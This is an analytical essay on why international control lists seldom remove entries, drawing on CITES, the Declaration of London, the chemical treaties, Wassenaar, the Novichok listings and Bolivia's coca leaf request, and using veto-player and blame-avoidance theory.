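Article XV of CITES, like the drug conventions, uses the same procedure for additions and removals, in this case for Appendices I and II. Removal is simpler for Appendix III, where a country lists a species of its own to get other countries' help in controlling trade. Under Article XVI, that country can withdraw the species at any time by notifying the secretariat.

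The stricter rules for removal came from resolutions that the CITES parties adopted later. At their first conference, in Berne in 1976, they set separate tests for adding and removing species. When they repealed those tests in 1994, they recorded that Resolution Conf. 1.1 had covered additions and moves from Appendix II up to Appendix I, while Resolution Conf. 1.2 had covered deletions.

The Berne criteria required much less evidence for listing a species than for deleting one. A government that proposed an addition was supposed to offer population surveys if it had them, but reports from reliable observers or signs of heavy trade could be enough. A government that proposed a deletion needed positive scientific evidence that the species could withstand the resulting trade, including a documented population survey, a trend showing recovery and an analysis of the likely trade. The parties justified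 the difference by explaining that a mistaken deletion could lead to the permanent loss of a species, whereas a mistaken listing would mean some paperwork for traders.

The reasoning is sound for a species that was in danger when the parties listed it, but it works less well for one that never was. Negotiators drew up the original appendices in 1973, three years before there were any criteria, and a species listed on weak evidence could be removed only on strong evidence. A poor country with a healthy population of some lizard might be unable to pay for the survey needed to remove it, and the lizard would then stay listed.

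According to CITES's *Criteria for Amendment of Appendices I and II*, the 1992 conference in Kyoto found the Berne criteria inadequate for amending the appendices and ordered a revision. Governments disagreed about how much to change. In comments on a draft, which CITES collected for the next conference, the United States wanted to fix only the parts of the Berne criteria that had proved inadequate. New Zealand worried that the new criteria might deter Pacific island states from listing species, because little was known about the species' status there or the effects of trade, even though many might be threatened. Another commenter argued that whoever uses an animal or plant should have to justify the use, which would leave the burden of proof where the Berne criteria had put it.

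CITES Resolution Conf. 9.24, adopted at Fort Lauderdale in 1994 to replace the earlier listing criteria, uses the same biological criteria for adding species to Appendix I and for removing them. A species belongs in Appendix I if trade affects it and its population is, for example, very small or in steep decline. If it no longer meets the criteria, it is a candidate for Appendix II. The resolution still treats adding and removing species differently in some ways, mostly in Annex 4, which covers precautionary measures.

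Under Annex 4, a species in Appendix I cannot leave the appendices in one step. The parties must first move it to Appendix II and then monitor the effects of trade for at least two intervals between conferences, or about six years when conferences are three years apart. The parties can add an unlisted species directly to Appendix I, without a waiting period.

Downgrading a species also requires a safeguard. The safeguard can be that there is no international demand for the species and that downgrading it would not stimulate trade in other protected species. If there is demand, either the conference must be satisfied with how the countries where the species lives manage and police the trade, or the proposal must include an export quota or a similar limit. The parties should not delete a species from Appendix II if it would probably qualify for listing again in the near future. This last rule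 addresses a problem that affects every control list. An animal may be doing well only because the controls are working, and a census alone would not reveal that.

The parties can revise these criteria more easily than the Stockholm criteria, which are in annexes that change only by consensus. The 1994 resolution recommended that it be fully reviewed before the twelfth conference. According to CITES's *Resolution Conf. 9.24 (Rev. CoP16)*, that conference, held in Santiago in 2002, approved procedures for the review.

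### Contraband in the First World War

The *Declaration concerning the Laws of Naval War* (1909), usually called the Declaration of London, is the extreme case, because a state could add to its lists of contraband without other states' consent. Contraband meant goods that a navy could seize from neutral ships in wartime. Article 22 listed eleven classes of absolute contraband, such as arms and warships, which a navy could seize if they were bound for any enemy territory. Article 24 listed fourteen classes of conditional contraband, including food, fuel and railway material, which it could seize only if they were meant for the enemy's armed forces or government. Article 28 listed seventeen classes of goods that could never be declared contraband, including raw cotton, rubber and metallic ores.

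A state could add an item by notifying other governments. Article 23 allowed it to add goods used exclusively for war to the absolute list, and Article 25 allowed it to add unlisted goods with both military and peaceful uses to the conditional list. Neither article gave states the general right to move goods to stricter lists that Evans describes. No article allowed a state to make food absolute contraband, because food has peaceful uses, and the goods in Article 28 could not be added to either list.

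Loosening also took a single notice, but it had less effect because Article 26 let a state waive its right to seize a listed item only "so far as it is concerned". A neutral merchant who shipped barbed wire to the German army would have gained little from a British waiver if the French navy could still seize the cargo. A single hostile state could make an item risky to ship, but all of them had to waive their rights before it was safe again. The Declaration had no procedure for taking an item off the list for everyone.

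Ten powers took part in the London conference, but the Declaration never entered into force, according to lagen.nu's *London Declaration on the Laws of Naval War, 1909*, which reproduces data from the Red Cross. Once the war began, states went well beyond what its articles allowed. One set of contraband rules, printed in The London Gazette in May 1915, put field glasses and "powder and explosives of all kinds" on the absolute list. The Declaration had treated field glasses, and explosives not specially prepared for war, as conditional contraband. According to *Prize law during the world war*, a legal history, governments declared many goods on the free list contraband, and prize courts, which ruled on captured ships and cargoes, often condemned them. British government orders had largely abandoned the distinction between absolute and conditional goods. Judges were slower to give it up, and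 many German decisions still depended on which of the Declaration's lists an article was on.

Evans blames the failure mainly on the freedom to move items to stricter lists. That gives too much weight to the drafting, because much of what states did was contrary to the text, which no state had a treaty obligation to follow. Wartime incentives explain the outcome better, since each addition let a navy stop more of the enemy's supplies and a waiver would have let some through.

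### Does the wording make the difference?

Parties with a written removal path have not used it more than the Stockholm parties have used their general power to amend, which suggests that missing text is not the main reason lists do not shrink. The Rotterdam parties have had a removal procedure in Article 9 since 2004 and have removed nothing. The Rotterdam Convention's *Text of the Convention* page describes their amendments of Annex III only as decisions to list additional chemicals. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention could approve an unopposed deletion without a vote, but they have not removed anything either.

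CITES fits even less well with the idea that strict rules keep control lists from shrinking. Its parties set the strictest rules for loosening controls of any treaty in the table, yet they have moved vicuña and Nile crocodile populations to a less strict appendix, while no chemical has been downgraded under the chemical treaties. The comparison is rough, because animal populations can recover and a chemical's toxicity does not fade, but it suggests that strict rules are not enough to stop governments from loosening controls when they want to.

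The demand for removal that drafters face or expect may shape what a treaty says about it. Countries that wanted to sell wildlife products gave the CITES parties a reason to decide what evidence a downgrading needs. The Stockholm negotiators may have left removal out because they could not imagine anyone asking for it, given that their first twelve chemicals included DDT and PCBs.

The lack of removal provisions therefore cannot be the main reason lists rarely shrink, although the evidence does not rule out a smaller effect. A removal article in the Stockholm Convention would establish in advance what a government had to prove and who would examine the proof, which might encourage a government already considering a proposal. The Rotterdam Convention settled those questions from the start, yet the records used to count removals contain no mention of a proposal to take a chemical off the list.

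## How consensus and voting rules hold entries in place

When governments cannot agree on a change to a control list, the old list stays in force. Drafters could instead have made every entry expire after ten years unless the parties renewed it, in which case deadlock would shrink the list. The Stockholm Convention has a default of this kind for its specific exemptions, which lapse unless the conference extends them. If its parties stopped agreeing, the controls would tighten, because every chemical would stay in the annexes while the time-limited exemptions expired.

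### Veto players and the gridlock interval

The political scientist George Tsebelis built a general theory around this default in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is anyone whose agreement is needed to change existing policy, so under consensus every participating government is one. Tsebelis argued that policy gets harder to change as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move apart, but that adding a veto player whose views lie between those of the existing ones makes no difference.

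Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998), a book about the United States Congress, offers a way to measure the effect through the gridlock interval, which is the range of existing policies for which no change can win the required majority. Suppose five governments decide how strictly to control a solvent, on a scale from 0 (no control) to 100 (a total ban). Their preferred levels are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, and each prefers whichever level is closer to its own. The current entry is set at 60.

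Under consensus, the gridlock interval runs from 30 to 70. The government at 70 refuses to lower the entry, and the governments at 60 and below refuse to raise it. If four votes out of five are enough, the interval shrinks to between 40 and 60, because the others can outvote one government at either end. Under a simple majority it shrinks to a single point, 50, and the three most relaxed governments would vote to lower the entry.

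Now suppose new research makes the solvent look safer, and every government lowers its preferred level by 10. The strictest one now wants exactly 60, so it blocks any cut. Under consensus, the entry stays where it is even though all five governments are less worried. If four votes were enough, the other four governments could lower it.

The example also works in reverse. If the research had made the solvent look more dangerous and every preferred level had risen by 10, the government at 40 would have blocked any tightening. Consensus makes an entry that is too weak as hard to change as one that is too strict, and it can also keep a new item off a list. It can therefore explain why entries persist, but not, by itself, why lists grow.

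A consensus rule that treats adding and removing entries alike can still produce a growing list, provided that new hazards appear faster than old ones fade. A chemical that no one controls yet has a control level of 0. If evidence of harm moves the five governments to preferred levels between 30 and 70, all of them gain from some control, and they can agree on an entry at 50. That entry is now inside the gridlock interval, where it stays until views have changed a great deal. However, one government with a large solvent industry and a preferred level of 0 can prevent the listing.

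### A slight reluctance, multiplied by 193

Consensus can also make lists grow because governments may be slightly more reluctant to accept a removal than an addition, for reasons related to blame. Suppose a change needs the consent of all 193 UN member states, and each state independently accepts it with probability *p*. The chance that all of them accept is *p*^193.

If *p* is 0.999 for an addition, the chance of unanimity is about 82 per cent. If *p* is 0.99 for a removal, the chance is about 14 per cent. Each government is less than one percentage point more reluctant about the removal, a difference no one could detect by interviewing diplomats. Out of 40 proposals of each kind, about 33 additions would pass but only about six removals, because the chance of unanimity depends on the expected number of objectors, which is about 0.2 for an addition and 1.9 for a removal.

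Values of *p* this close to 1 are more plausible than they look, because consensus requires only that no government object, and most governments have no stake in most chemicals.

| Chance that each state accepts | All of 42 states accept | All of 193 states accept | At least two thirds of 193 states accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 96% | 82% | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 66% | 14% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |
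| 0.7 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 85% |
| 0.6 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3% |

Under a two-thirds rule, which takes 129 votes out of 193, both kinds of proposal are practically certain to pass, whether *p* is 0.999 or 0.99, because one or two exceptional governments can no longer block a proposal. Moderate differences still matter a great deal when support is close to the threshold. A fall in *p* from 0.7 to 0.6 cuts the chance of success from 85 to 3 per cent. If removals fail under a two-thirds rule, it is because many governments dislike them.

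These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts, because governments do not decide independently. Many read the same scientific reports and follow a regional group. If the 193 states acted as 20 solid blocs, each with a 0.99 chance of accepting, the probability of unanimity would be 82 per cent instead of 14. The gap between additions and removals would narrow to 98 against 82 per cent.

Uneven stakes have the opposite effect. Suppose 192 states always accept and the last one, which makes the chemical, accepts one time in ten. The average *p* is about 0.995, so the formula would give unanimity a 41 per cent chance, but the true chance is 10 per cent. This example is closer to how consensus usually fails, because the objections usually come from one or a few governments with a definite interest in the item.

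Such governments also tend to raise the same objection at successive conferences. Under the Rotterdam Convention, for example, a few governments blocked the listing of the pesticides fenthion and paraquat for a decade or more. A removal with a 14 per cent chance of passing at any one conference would therefore take longer than the average of seven attempts expected if each outcome were independent.

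Negotiators also change a proposal's text to win over objectors, which the formula does not account for. For an addition, they can grant exemptions, which make the listing easier to pass but weaker. A full removal leaves them less to offer objectors, although its supporters could settle for a downgrading or a higher threshold.

### A year in the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement, the export control group for conventional arms and dual-use goods, has 42 members and decides everything by consensus. Evans described how it handles about 60 proposals a year. A member that wants to remove an underwater lamp from the list, for example, fills in a form with thirteen sections, including the current and proposed wording, a technical justification and the lamp's foreign availability, meaning how easily buyers can get it from states outside the group. The member uploads the form in early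 March, and the other members have until June to work out a position.

The members' experts meet for two weeks in June. They settle some proposals quickly, set up working groups for the rest, and end with a poll of where each government stands on each one. The governments bargain over wording and numbers during the summer, and the experts meet again in autumn. If no one still objects, the text goes to the annual plenary in December. Each member then has to change its export rules, which takes some of them almost a year.

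The group's selection criteria are whether an item is a key element of military capability, whether outsiders supply it, whether governments can actually control it and whether another export control group already covers it. A proposal must also describe the item clearly and objectively. Governments that want to widen a control usually cite a security need. A 2007 proposal on fibre lasers, for instance, included a warning that they could power portable weapons for dazzling soldiers. The usual argument for narrowing a control is that the current text fails one of the criteria.

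Governments do not have to consent to removing an entry, even though failing one criterion can be enough to justify removal. A member can accept that shops in non-member countries sell the lamp and still object.

If the experts cannot agree, they either drop the proposal or carry it over to the next year. By an unspoken rule, a proposal can stay on the table for only three years before its sponsor has to withdraw and reformulate it. (In a passing comparison with the missile group, Evans puts the limit at two.) The limit spares the experts from endless repetition, but it also favors existing entries, which have no time limit and stay on the list when a proposal to remove them runs out of time.

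Some vetoes have nothing to do with the item. According to Evans, several states have blocked every list change in a given year to make a larger political point. Such a blanket veto stops additions and removals alike, so it doesn't favor growth over shrinkage. It violates the independence assumption in another way, because the year's 60 proposals fail together.

Even so, consensus among dozens of governments can produce a lot of change. When the Nuclear Suppliers Group reviewed its lists between 2010 and 2013, its members considered about 120 proposals and approved 54. Most of the proposals would have reworded an entry. Only a few would have deleted one, so removals were already scarce before any government could veto them.

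### Deadlock since 2022

Wassenaar replaced CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western states withheld technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom had 17 members at the end, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. With a *p* of 0.99, 17 states would all accept a change 84 per cent of the time, and 42 states only 66 per cent. Russia's membership mattered more than the increase in numbers, because it added what Tsebelis calls a veto player, and one whose preferences could end up far from those of the others.

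That happened in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, another member. Since then the group has failed to adopt several major proposals for new entries. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, wrote in June 2026 that Russia has been vetoing additions in Wassenaar, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime. It called this arguably the most significant challenge the export control groups face.

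Russia's vetoes may extend beyond the lists to membership. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* relays a Radio Free Europe report that Moscow is blocking Montenegro's membership. Relations between the two governments have been tense since Montenegro moved to join NATO, but the Russian embassy did not answer the broadcaster's questions, so the motive is unconfirmed.

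The deadlock is only partial. In 2024 the members agreed on new controls for sub-orbital spacecraft and for technology to make certain metal powders used in 3D printing, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024). In 2025 they removed entries for some temperature sensors and for underwater vision and light systems, which they now considered to have no military significance. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports these removals and a series of updates, but no new controls.

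At its latest plenary, the group loosened its list while a veto held up major additions, which is the reverse of a ratchet. This still fits the theory, because no member had a reason to defend the controls on underwater lamps, whereas Russia had obvious reasons to oppose controls on technology it might want to buy.

Controls still grew outside the group. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a late 2024 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the governments that tightened their own rules that year. France began in February with quantum computing and advanced semiconductors. Britain, Canada, Italy, Japan, Norway and others followed with controls on much the same technologies. In September the United States introduced a licence exception for 24 technologies, which eases exports to countries with equivalent controls and so gives other countries a reason to copy the American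 list.

The European Union found this harder, because the European Commission may add items to the common list only if member states have accepted commitments to control them under the export control groups or treaties. According to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), member states got around this limit in May 2025 by accepting commitments to control items whose listing had stalled in Wassenaar, and the Commission then put those items in a new series of EU-only entries. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) cites a European Parliament briefing that described the step as a way to sidestep the Russian veto.

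The member states accepted a second set of commitments in April 2026, and the resulting list took effect on 20 November 2026. It adds data-centre chips below the performance level that the Union already controlled, along with chipmaking equipment and several items from other industries. It also includes changes that the export control groups had agreed by consensus, many of which relaxed controls. For example, the threshold for rechargeable battery cells rose from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram.

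This split shows that controls are easier to add than to remove, which is not apparent from the group's voting rule alone. Members may add to the joint list at home but not subtract from it, so the list sets a minimum. Vetoing an addition only delays new controls or leaves members to adopt them separately, while vetoing a removal keeps the old controls in force everywhere. The EU-only entries are easier to undo. In 2026 the EU narrowed one, without needing Russia's consent, by no longer controlling the general technology for developing and producing quantum computers.

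When countries set controls separately, exporters face different rules in different countries and buyers can look for the weakest. Some officials have therefore discussed a "Wassenaar minus one", a version of the group without Russia. The arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member, and CSIS notes that an expulsion would need the agreement of all 42 members, including Russia. Russia could therefore block its own expulsion and keep its veto over changes to the list.

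As of late November 2026, the group is still operating but has not agreed on several of the proposals that matter most to its Western members. Experts still use it to discuss controls that governments then adopt outside it, as they did with quantum computers and semiconductors. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter summary from the institute's 2026 yearbook, reports that states made no significant effort in 2025 to dismantle the existing agreements. But the United States has become less involved. In March 2025 its Department of Commerce reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings. The next plenary is due in December 2026.

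### The pentachlorophenol vote

The Stockholm Convention gives its parties a way to overcome a lone objector. At the May 2015 conference, the parties considered three chemicals for listing, and each met resistance. The meeting report of the Stockholm Convention (2015) describes how they dealt with it.

One government could not accept the listing of polychlorinated naphthalenes because its industry still used them. It later presented a revised text with a specific exemption, which the conference adopted. For hexachlorobutadiene, the parties agreed to list the chemical in Annex A but sent the question of Annex C, on unintentional releases, back to the review committee. Several delegations accepted this reluctantly, saying the committee had already done the work. In both cases, consensus allowed the addition but reduced what it covered.

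Pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative, was the third. One government opposed putting it in Annex A and, in the final moments of the meeting, proposed Annex B instead, with permission to keep using a related salt in fibreboard and particle board for at least ten years. Other delegations objected that this should have come up during the long negotiations in the working group. One delegation declared that the parties had exhausted every effort at consensus and called for a vote.

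Ninety parties voted for the listing, two voted against and eight abstained. The three-quarters rule required 69 yes votes if abstentions do not count and 75 if they do, so the listing had enough support either way. Under strict consensus, a single government could have kept the chemical off the list.

Several delegations regretted the vote, and one said that future decisions should rest on consensus so that all parties would feel ownership of them. A government that had abstained complained that no one knew how many parties were present, so no one could tell whether the majority was large enough. The conference had been attended by 153 parties. If all of them had counted, the listing would have needed 115 votes and failed.

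Governments value consensus for its own sake, so a right to vote can go unused for long periods. It may still affect negotiations, because an objector that knows the others can outvote it has a reason to accept an exemption while one is on offer. Under the Stockholm Convention, a government that loses a vote can still opt out, which makes outvoting it less drastic.

The Rotterdam Convention does not let parties vote on a listing when they fail to reach consensus. That may help explain why the Stockholm parties could act on chlorpyrifos in 2025 and the Rotterdam parties could not, although the Stockholm parties can also win over objectors by granting exemptions.

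One government can block a removal under consensus, but under the three-quarters rule it takes about a quarter of those voting. If the 92 parties that voted yes or no in 2015 had been deciding whether to delist a chemical, 24 would have had to vote against removal to keep it listed. This barrier is much lower than Wassenaar's, yet the Stockholm parties have delisted nothing, while Wassenaar's members removed several entries in 2025 with the consent of all 42 governments. The comparison is not a clean test, because technology loses its military value faster than a persistent chemical loses its toxicity, and companies ask for their products to come off export lists. Still, the result would be surprising if consensus were the main obstacle to removals, and a voting rule affects only the removals that governments propose.

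## Why governments avoid proposing removal

No government appears to have proposed removing a chemical from any of the three chemical treaties. There may have been no outdated chemical to remove, but an official who knew of one would have had reasons not to mention it.

Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about earning credit for popular ones. He traced this to a negativity bias among voters, who react more strongly to losses than to gains. A politician avoiding blame chooses the option least likely to bring it, even when another option has a better expected result.

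A government can attract more blame for removing a dangerous chemical from a control list than for keeping a harmless one on it. The cost of keeping a harmless chemical listed is spread over many firms and customers, most of whom never learn that a treaty is the reason a product is more expensive or unavailable. Removing a dangerous one may lead to identifiable victims, and journalists can find the proposal and the name of the ministry that sent it. The CITES criteria of 1976 weighed the harm that each mistake would do, which can be the same even when the blame differs.

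Weaver's strategies for avoiding blame include passing the buck, finding a scapegoat, joining the side that is about to win, and keeping a question off the agenda. Keeping a removal off the agenda is easy because an old entry stays in force if nobody mentions it. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish blame avoidance in anticipation of trouble from blame avoidance afterward. Not proposing a removal is the anticipatory kind, and it leaves no record, so the theory is hard to test on treaties.

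### An official's calculation

Suppose a ministry official is deciding whether to propose delisting tarnolene, the imaginary flame retardant. Her scientists think there is a 95 per cent chance that it is harmless. Delisting will save manufacturers and their customers $200 million if it is harmless, but do $1 billion of damage if it isn't. The expected benefit to society is 0.95 × $200 million − 0.05 × $1 billion, or $140 million.

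The official's own incentives are different. A successful delisting would get her a line in an annual report, worth 1 point to her. A disaster would end her career, which she counts as a loss of 100 points. If she does nothing, she scores zero, because nobody will ask why a thirty-year-old entry is still listed. With a 5% chance of disaster, proposing the removal has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100, or about −4 points, so she doesn't propose it.

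Society gains from the removal if the chance of danger is below one in six (about 17 per cent), but the official gains only if it is below 1 in 101 (about 1 per cent). Between those figures, she does better by refusing, even though the public would gain from the removal. Above 17 per cent, an official who cared only about the public would also refuse, so a refusal alone does not show her motive.

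The result also depends on the assumption that doing nothing scores zero. Suppose a manufacturer with a factory in the minister's constituency complains about the listing every month, which lowers the official's score for doing nothing to −5. Proposing the removal, at −4, is now the safer choice. This may be why removals happen in the export control groups, where companies often ask for them.

Blame avoidance predicts that lists will grow only where the losers from a new listing are few, weak or in another country. Adding an item imposes losses, as removing one does, and those losses are obvious to a manufacturer whose product is about to become illegal.

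### Experiments on action and inaction

The example assumes that people blame an official more for a harmful act than for a harmful failure to act, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. In an experiment by Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron (1991), people read about a tennis player who knows that a salad dressing will make his opponent ill. In one version he recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing when the opponent orders it. In both versions he wants his opponent to get ill, but many readers judged him more harshly when he recommended the dressing.

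Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated the experiment with 313 people, each of whom read only one version. Those who read about the recommendation rated the player's behaviour as more immoral by a little under half a standard deviation. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had read about the recommendation would give the harsher rating about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the version they read made no difference.

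That effect is modest, far below the 100 to 1 ratio in the tarnolene example. The experiment supports the direction of the official's fears but gives little evidence of their size. Its participants also judged a man who wished someone harm, and they had no stake in the answer. A diplomat usually means well, acts on instructions and shares the decision with many other governments, which should reduce the blame for a mistake. But diplomats also answer to ministers and journalists, who remember mistakes for a long time.

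Research on real politicians is closer to a ministry official's situation. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* describes a study by Donald Moynihan and Poul Nielsen, who found that performance data made elected officials more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible, but only when the data suggested poor performance. A civil servant who gets blame for failures and no credit for successes has incentives much like those in the example. But the study compared good results with bad ones and did not test whether politicians punish action more than inaction.

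### The additions after Salisbury

In March 2018, someone used a Novichok nerve agent to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent living in Salisbury, England. The Soviet Union developed Novichoks during the Cold War. The attack also poisoned Skripal's daughter and two police officers. In June, two people in nearby Amesbury found a discarded perfume bottle that contained the same kind of nerve agent. One of them, Dawn Sturgess, sprayed it on her wrists and died nine days later. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

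The Novichoks were not on the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) explain in *Updating the CWC* that Western governments knew of them by the 1990s but kept them out of the treaty negotiations, because listing them could have exposed intelligence sources and drawn attention to a new class of weapon. Those reasons weakened in 2009, when a former Soviet chemist described the agents in a book, but the parties did not change the schedules for another decade.

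After the Salisbury attack, any government could expect to be asked why Novichok agents were not listed, a question few people outside the field would have raised before. This made it harder to stay silent. Listing the agents also harmed almost no one, since the OPCW's scientific advisers reportedly found no peaceful use for them.

Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichoks in October 2018. Russia responded a month later with a five-part proposal. The first two parts covered narrower versions of the same two families, and the third covered one other Novichok. The fourth covered two families of carbamates, a chemically unrelated type of nerve agent that the United States had researched during the Cold War but never made into weapons. The fifth covered a group of chemicals that some sources had described as alternative structures for Novichoks.

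In January 2019, the OPCW's Executive Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus. In February it declined to recommend Russia's proposal because members disagreed over whether the fifth group met the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia formally objected to the joint proposal in April, which sent both proposals to the conference of the parties. Russia also suggested merging the two texts, but the three Western sponsors insisted on separate decisions.

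By September, the OPCW's staff had concluded that the fifth group did not belong in Schedule 1, and Russia dropped it. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus in November.

It is hard to tell here whether governments were avoiding blame or responding to new information, because the attack gave them reason to do both. It proved that someone was willing to use the agents, so even a government that cared only about safety would have had good reason to propose a listing. Blame avoidance is more useful for explaining Russia's conduct. Once the fifth group had failed, a further objection would have made Russia the main obstacle to controlling a weapon it denied having used. Weaver's idea of joining the winning side fits what Russia did next.

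But Russia also got much of what it had asked for, including the listing of chemicals associated with American research. The new rules may also have placed little burden on it. In April 2018 it had announced the demolition of the research centre where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichoks originated. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that Russia would not have to declare the site if it finished the demolition before the amendment took effect in June 2020.

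Only one of the four new entries covers the agent reportedly used in Salisbury. The carbamates had not been used in any such attack, and without the bargaining over the Novichoks they would probably still be unlisted. One visible event thus led to more additions than it called for. But such an event doesn't guarantee a listing. The poisoning of the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny in 2020 appears to have involved a Novichok outside the amended schedules, and by 2025 Schedule 1 had not grown since the 2019 decisions.

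### Bolivia's request on coca leaf

Removals rarely have an event like Salisbury to prompt them, but in 2023 Bolivia sought one by requesting a review of coca leaf, which has been in Schedule I of the 1961 drug convention, alongside cocaine, from the beginning. People in the Andes chew the leaf or drink it as tea, and *The World Health Organization coca review* (Jelsma, 2026) describes its mild stimulant effect as comparable to that of coffee. WHO's expert committees decided in the 1950s that coca chewing was a form of addiction. Jelsma, who has long argued for removing the leaf, says the committees relied on biased data and racist arguments.

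Bolivia's politicians had different incentives from the official in the tarnolene example. Coca growers and chewers vote there, and they know which rule they object to. Bolivia had already rejoined the convention in 2013 with a reservation that permits traditional use on its territory, according to Diario Libre's *Los cultivos de hoja de coca en Bolivia se incrementaron* (2026). Colombia endorsed the new request a year after Bolivia made it.

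WHO commissioned four teams of academics, who spent more than a year reviewing the scientific literature. They found that coca leaf had little potential for dependence, and they found no evidence that it caused "clinically meaningful public health harms". WHO also sent every member state a questionnaire and held public hearings. Fourteen members of its Expert Committee on Drug Dependence met in October 2025 to decide what to recommend.

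FDA's *International Drug Scheduling; Convention on Psychotropic Substances; Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (2026), a notice from the American drug regulator, reprints the committee's reasons. The committee knew of no documented fatal overdose from traditional use. In one study of more than 1,300 people who had chewed coca, 2.3 per cent met the criterion for dependence. The evidence for medical benefits was limited. The committee concluded that chewing the leaf or drinking it as tea did not appear to pose a particularly serious risk to public health, although the safety of long-term use was not well documented.

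The committee recommended keeping the leaf in Schedule I anyway, for two reasons. First, a substance qualifies for control under the 1961 convention if it is "convertible" into a drug already listed, even if it does not resemble one. The committee held that coca leaf meets this test because illicit manufacturers can easily and profitably obtain cocaine from it. Second, coca cultivation and cocaine production had both risen sharply, and the committee thought that "reducing or removing" controls on the leaf could pose an especially serious risk.

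The Commission on Narcotic Drugs considered the recommendation on coca leaf in March 2026. It held no vote because, as WHO (2026) explains, the recommendation proposed no change. The Commission could not substitute its own proposal, so governments that wanted the leaf removed had nothing to vote for. At the same session, the Commission added three synthetic drugs to the schedules.

As of late November 2026, coca leaf is still in Schedule I. FDA's *International Drug Scheduling; Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs; Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (2026) names eight substances for the next round of reviews, and coca leaf is not one of them. Bolivia's new government took office in November 2025. In March 2026, its minister told the Commission about plans to monitor coca crops and cooperate with other countries against trafficking, according to Infobae's *Bolivia presenta en la ONU su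 política antidrogas basada en cinco ejes* (2026). Any wider reform may have to wait for an independent panel on the drug control system, whose conclusions governments are due to discuss in 2027.

### Blame, treaty wording or evidence

The case for blame avoidance comes mainly from *Coca review denouement*, by Jelsma and Walsh. They write that a recommendation to remove coca leaf from the schedules altogether would have been the first of its kind since the convention took effect, and that many governments and officials wanted to avoid the controversy. The United States told the Commission in October 2025 that removal would "only reward the narcoterrorists". France warned that more cocaine would become available, and Peru that organised crime would benefit. If cocaine deaths had risen after removal, for any reason, these warnings would have made its supporters easy to blame.

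WHO also faced political pressure over coca. According to Jelsma, a WHO research project concluded in 1995 that traditional use had no apparent negative health effects, but the United States blocked publication of the study by threatening to cut WHO's funding. Unlike blame, such a threat can stop an official who does not fear public criticism.

Jelsma and Walsh argue that the committee stretched the treaty to reach a safe answer. Conversion changes one substance into another, while extraction removes a substance already present. The committee acknowledged that making cocaine from the leaf is, by chemical definition, an extraction. Jelsma and Walsh say that only precursors, the chemicals manufacturers turn into a drug, had previously been scheduled as convertible. They add that earlier reviews of cannabis, khat, kratom and poppy straw never recommended control on the basis of convertibility.

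CND Blog's *Interactive dialogue on the WHO ECDD recommendations following the critical review* (2025) reports that Deus Mubangizi, a WHO director, defended the broader reading at a meeting in Vienna in December 2025. He said "convertible" covers any process that turns a substance into a controlled one, and he appealed to the "spirit" of the convention. The American delegate, whose government welcomed the recommendation, still asked whether the word really means "extractable" and whether the committee had taken legal advice. WHO officials answered that it had, from their own lawyers and from two UN drug control bodies.

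This legal argument was more than thirty years old when the committee applied it to Bolivia's request in 2025. In 1992, an earlier committee had said that the coca leaf was in the right schedule because cocaine is readily extractable from it. That committee had not carried out a full review, and it also wondered whether banning traditional plant products did more social harm than good.

Officials may also have refused removal because they believed the danger was real. Global cocaine production rose by 34 per cent in 2023 to more than 3,700 tonnes, according to Infobae's *Gustavo Petro llegó a Europa después de votar* (2026). In the United States, nearly 30,000 overdose deaths involved cocaine that year. In Bolivia, farmers grew coca on 36,400 hectares in 2025, while national law allows 22,000. An official who saw these figures could reasonably hesitate to relax any control on coca, the raw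 material for cocaine, even if they weren't worried about their own reputation.

One participant in Vienna asked how Schedule I could be preventing cocaine production when production had soared with coca leaf listed for more than sixty years. Mubangizi replied, "We cannot drop it because we are not able to enforce it." The production figures don't show who was right, because without the listing production might have grown just as fast, which would mean the listing is useless, or faster, which would mean the listing has slowed it.

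A stronger objection is that removal would leave most of the controls on cocaine in place. Jelsma and Walsh list several articles of the 1961 and 1988 conventions on coca cultivation and the use of the leaf for cocaine, and say that these would still apply. On their reading, delisting would permit non-medical uses such as tea while licensing and trade controls continued. The committee did not explain which controls on cocaine would be lost. ENCOD's *Oral and written statement submitted to 48th ECDD* (2025), from a group that favours reform, went further and argued that an effective removal would be legally impossible without amending the convention itself. If so, granting Bolivia's request would have changed less than supporters hoped or opponents feared.

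The scientific evidence explains the committee's recommendation least well, because findings on what coca leaf does to people who chew it favoured looser control, while findings on how easily others can make cocaine from it favoured stricter control. The committee used the treaty's wording to decide which question mattered, and its reading of that wording is the best single explanation for the recommendation. Blame avoidance probably made that reading more attractive, but the published reasons can't show how much, because a committee worried about blame would have written much the same text as one worried about cocaine.

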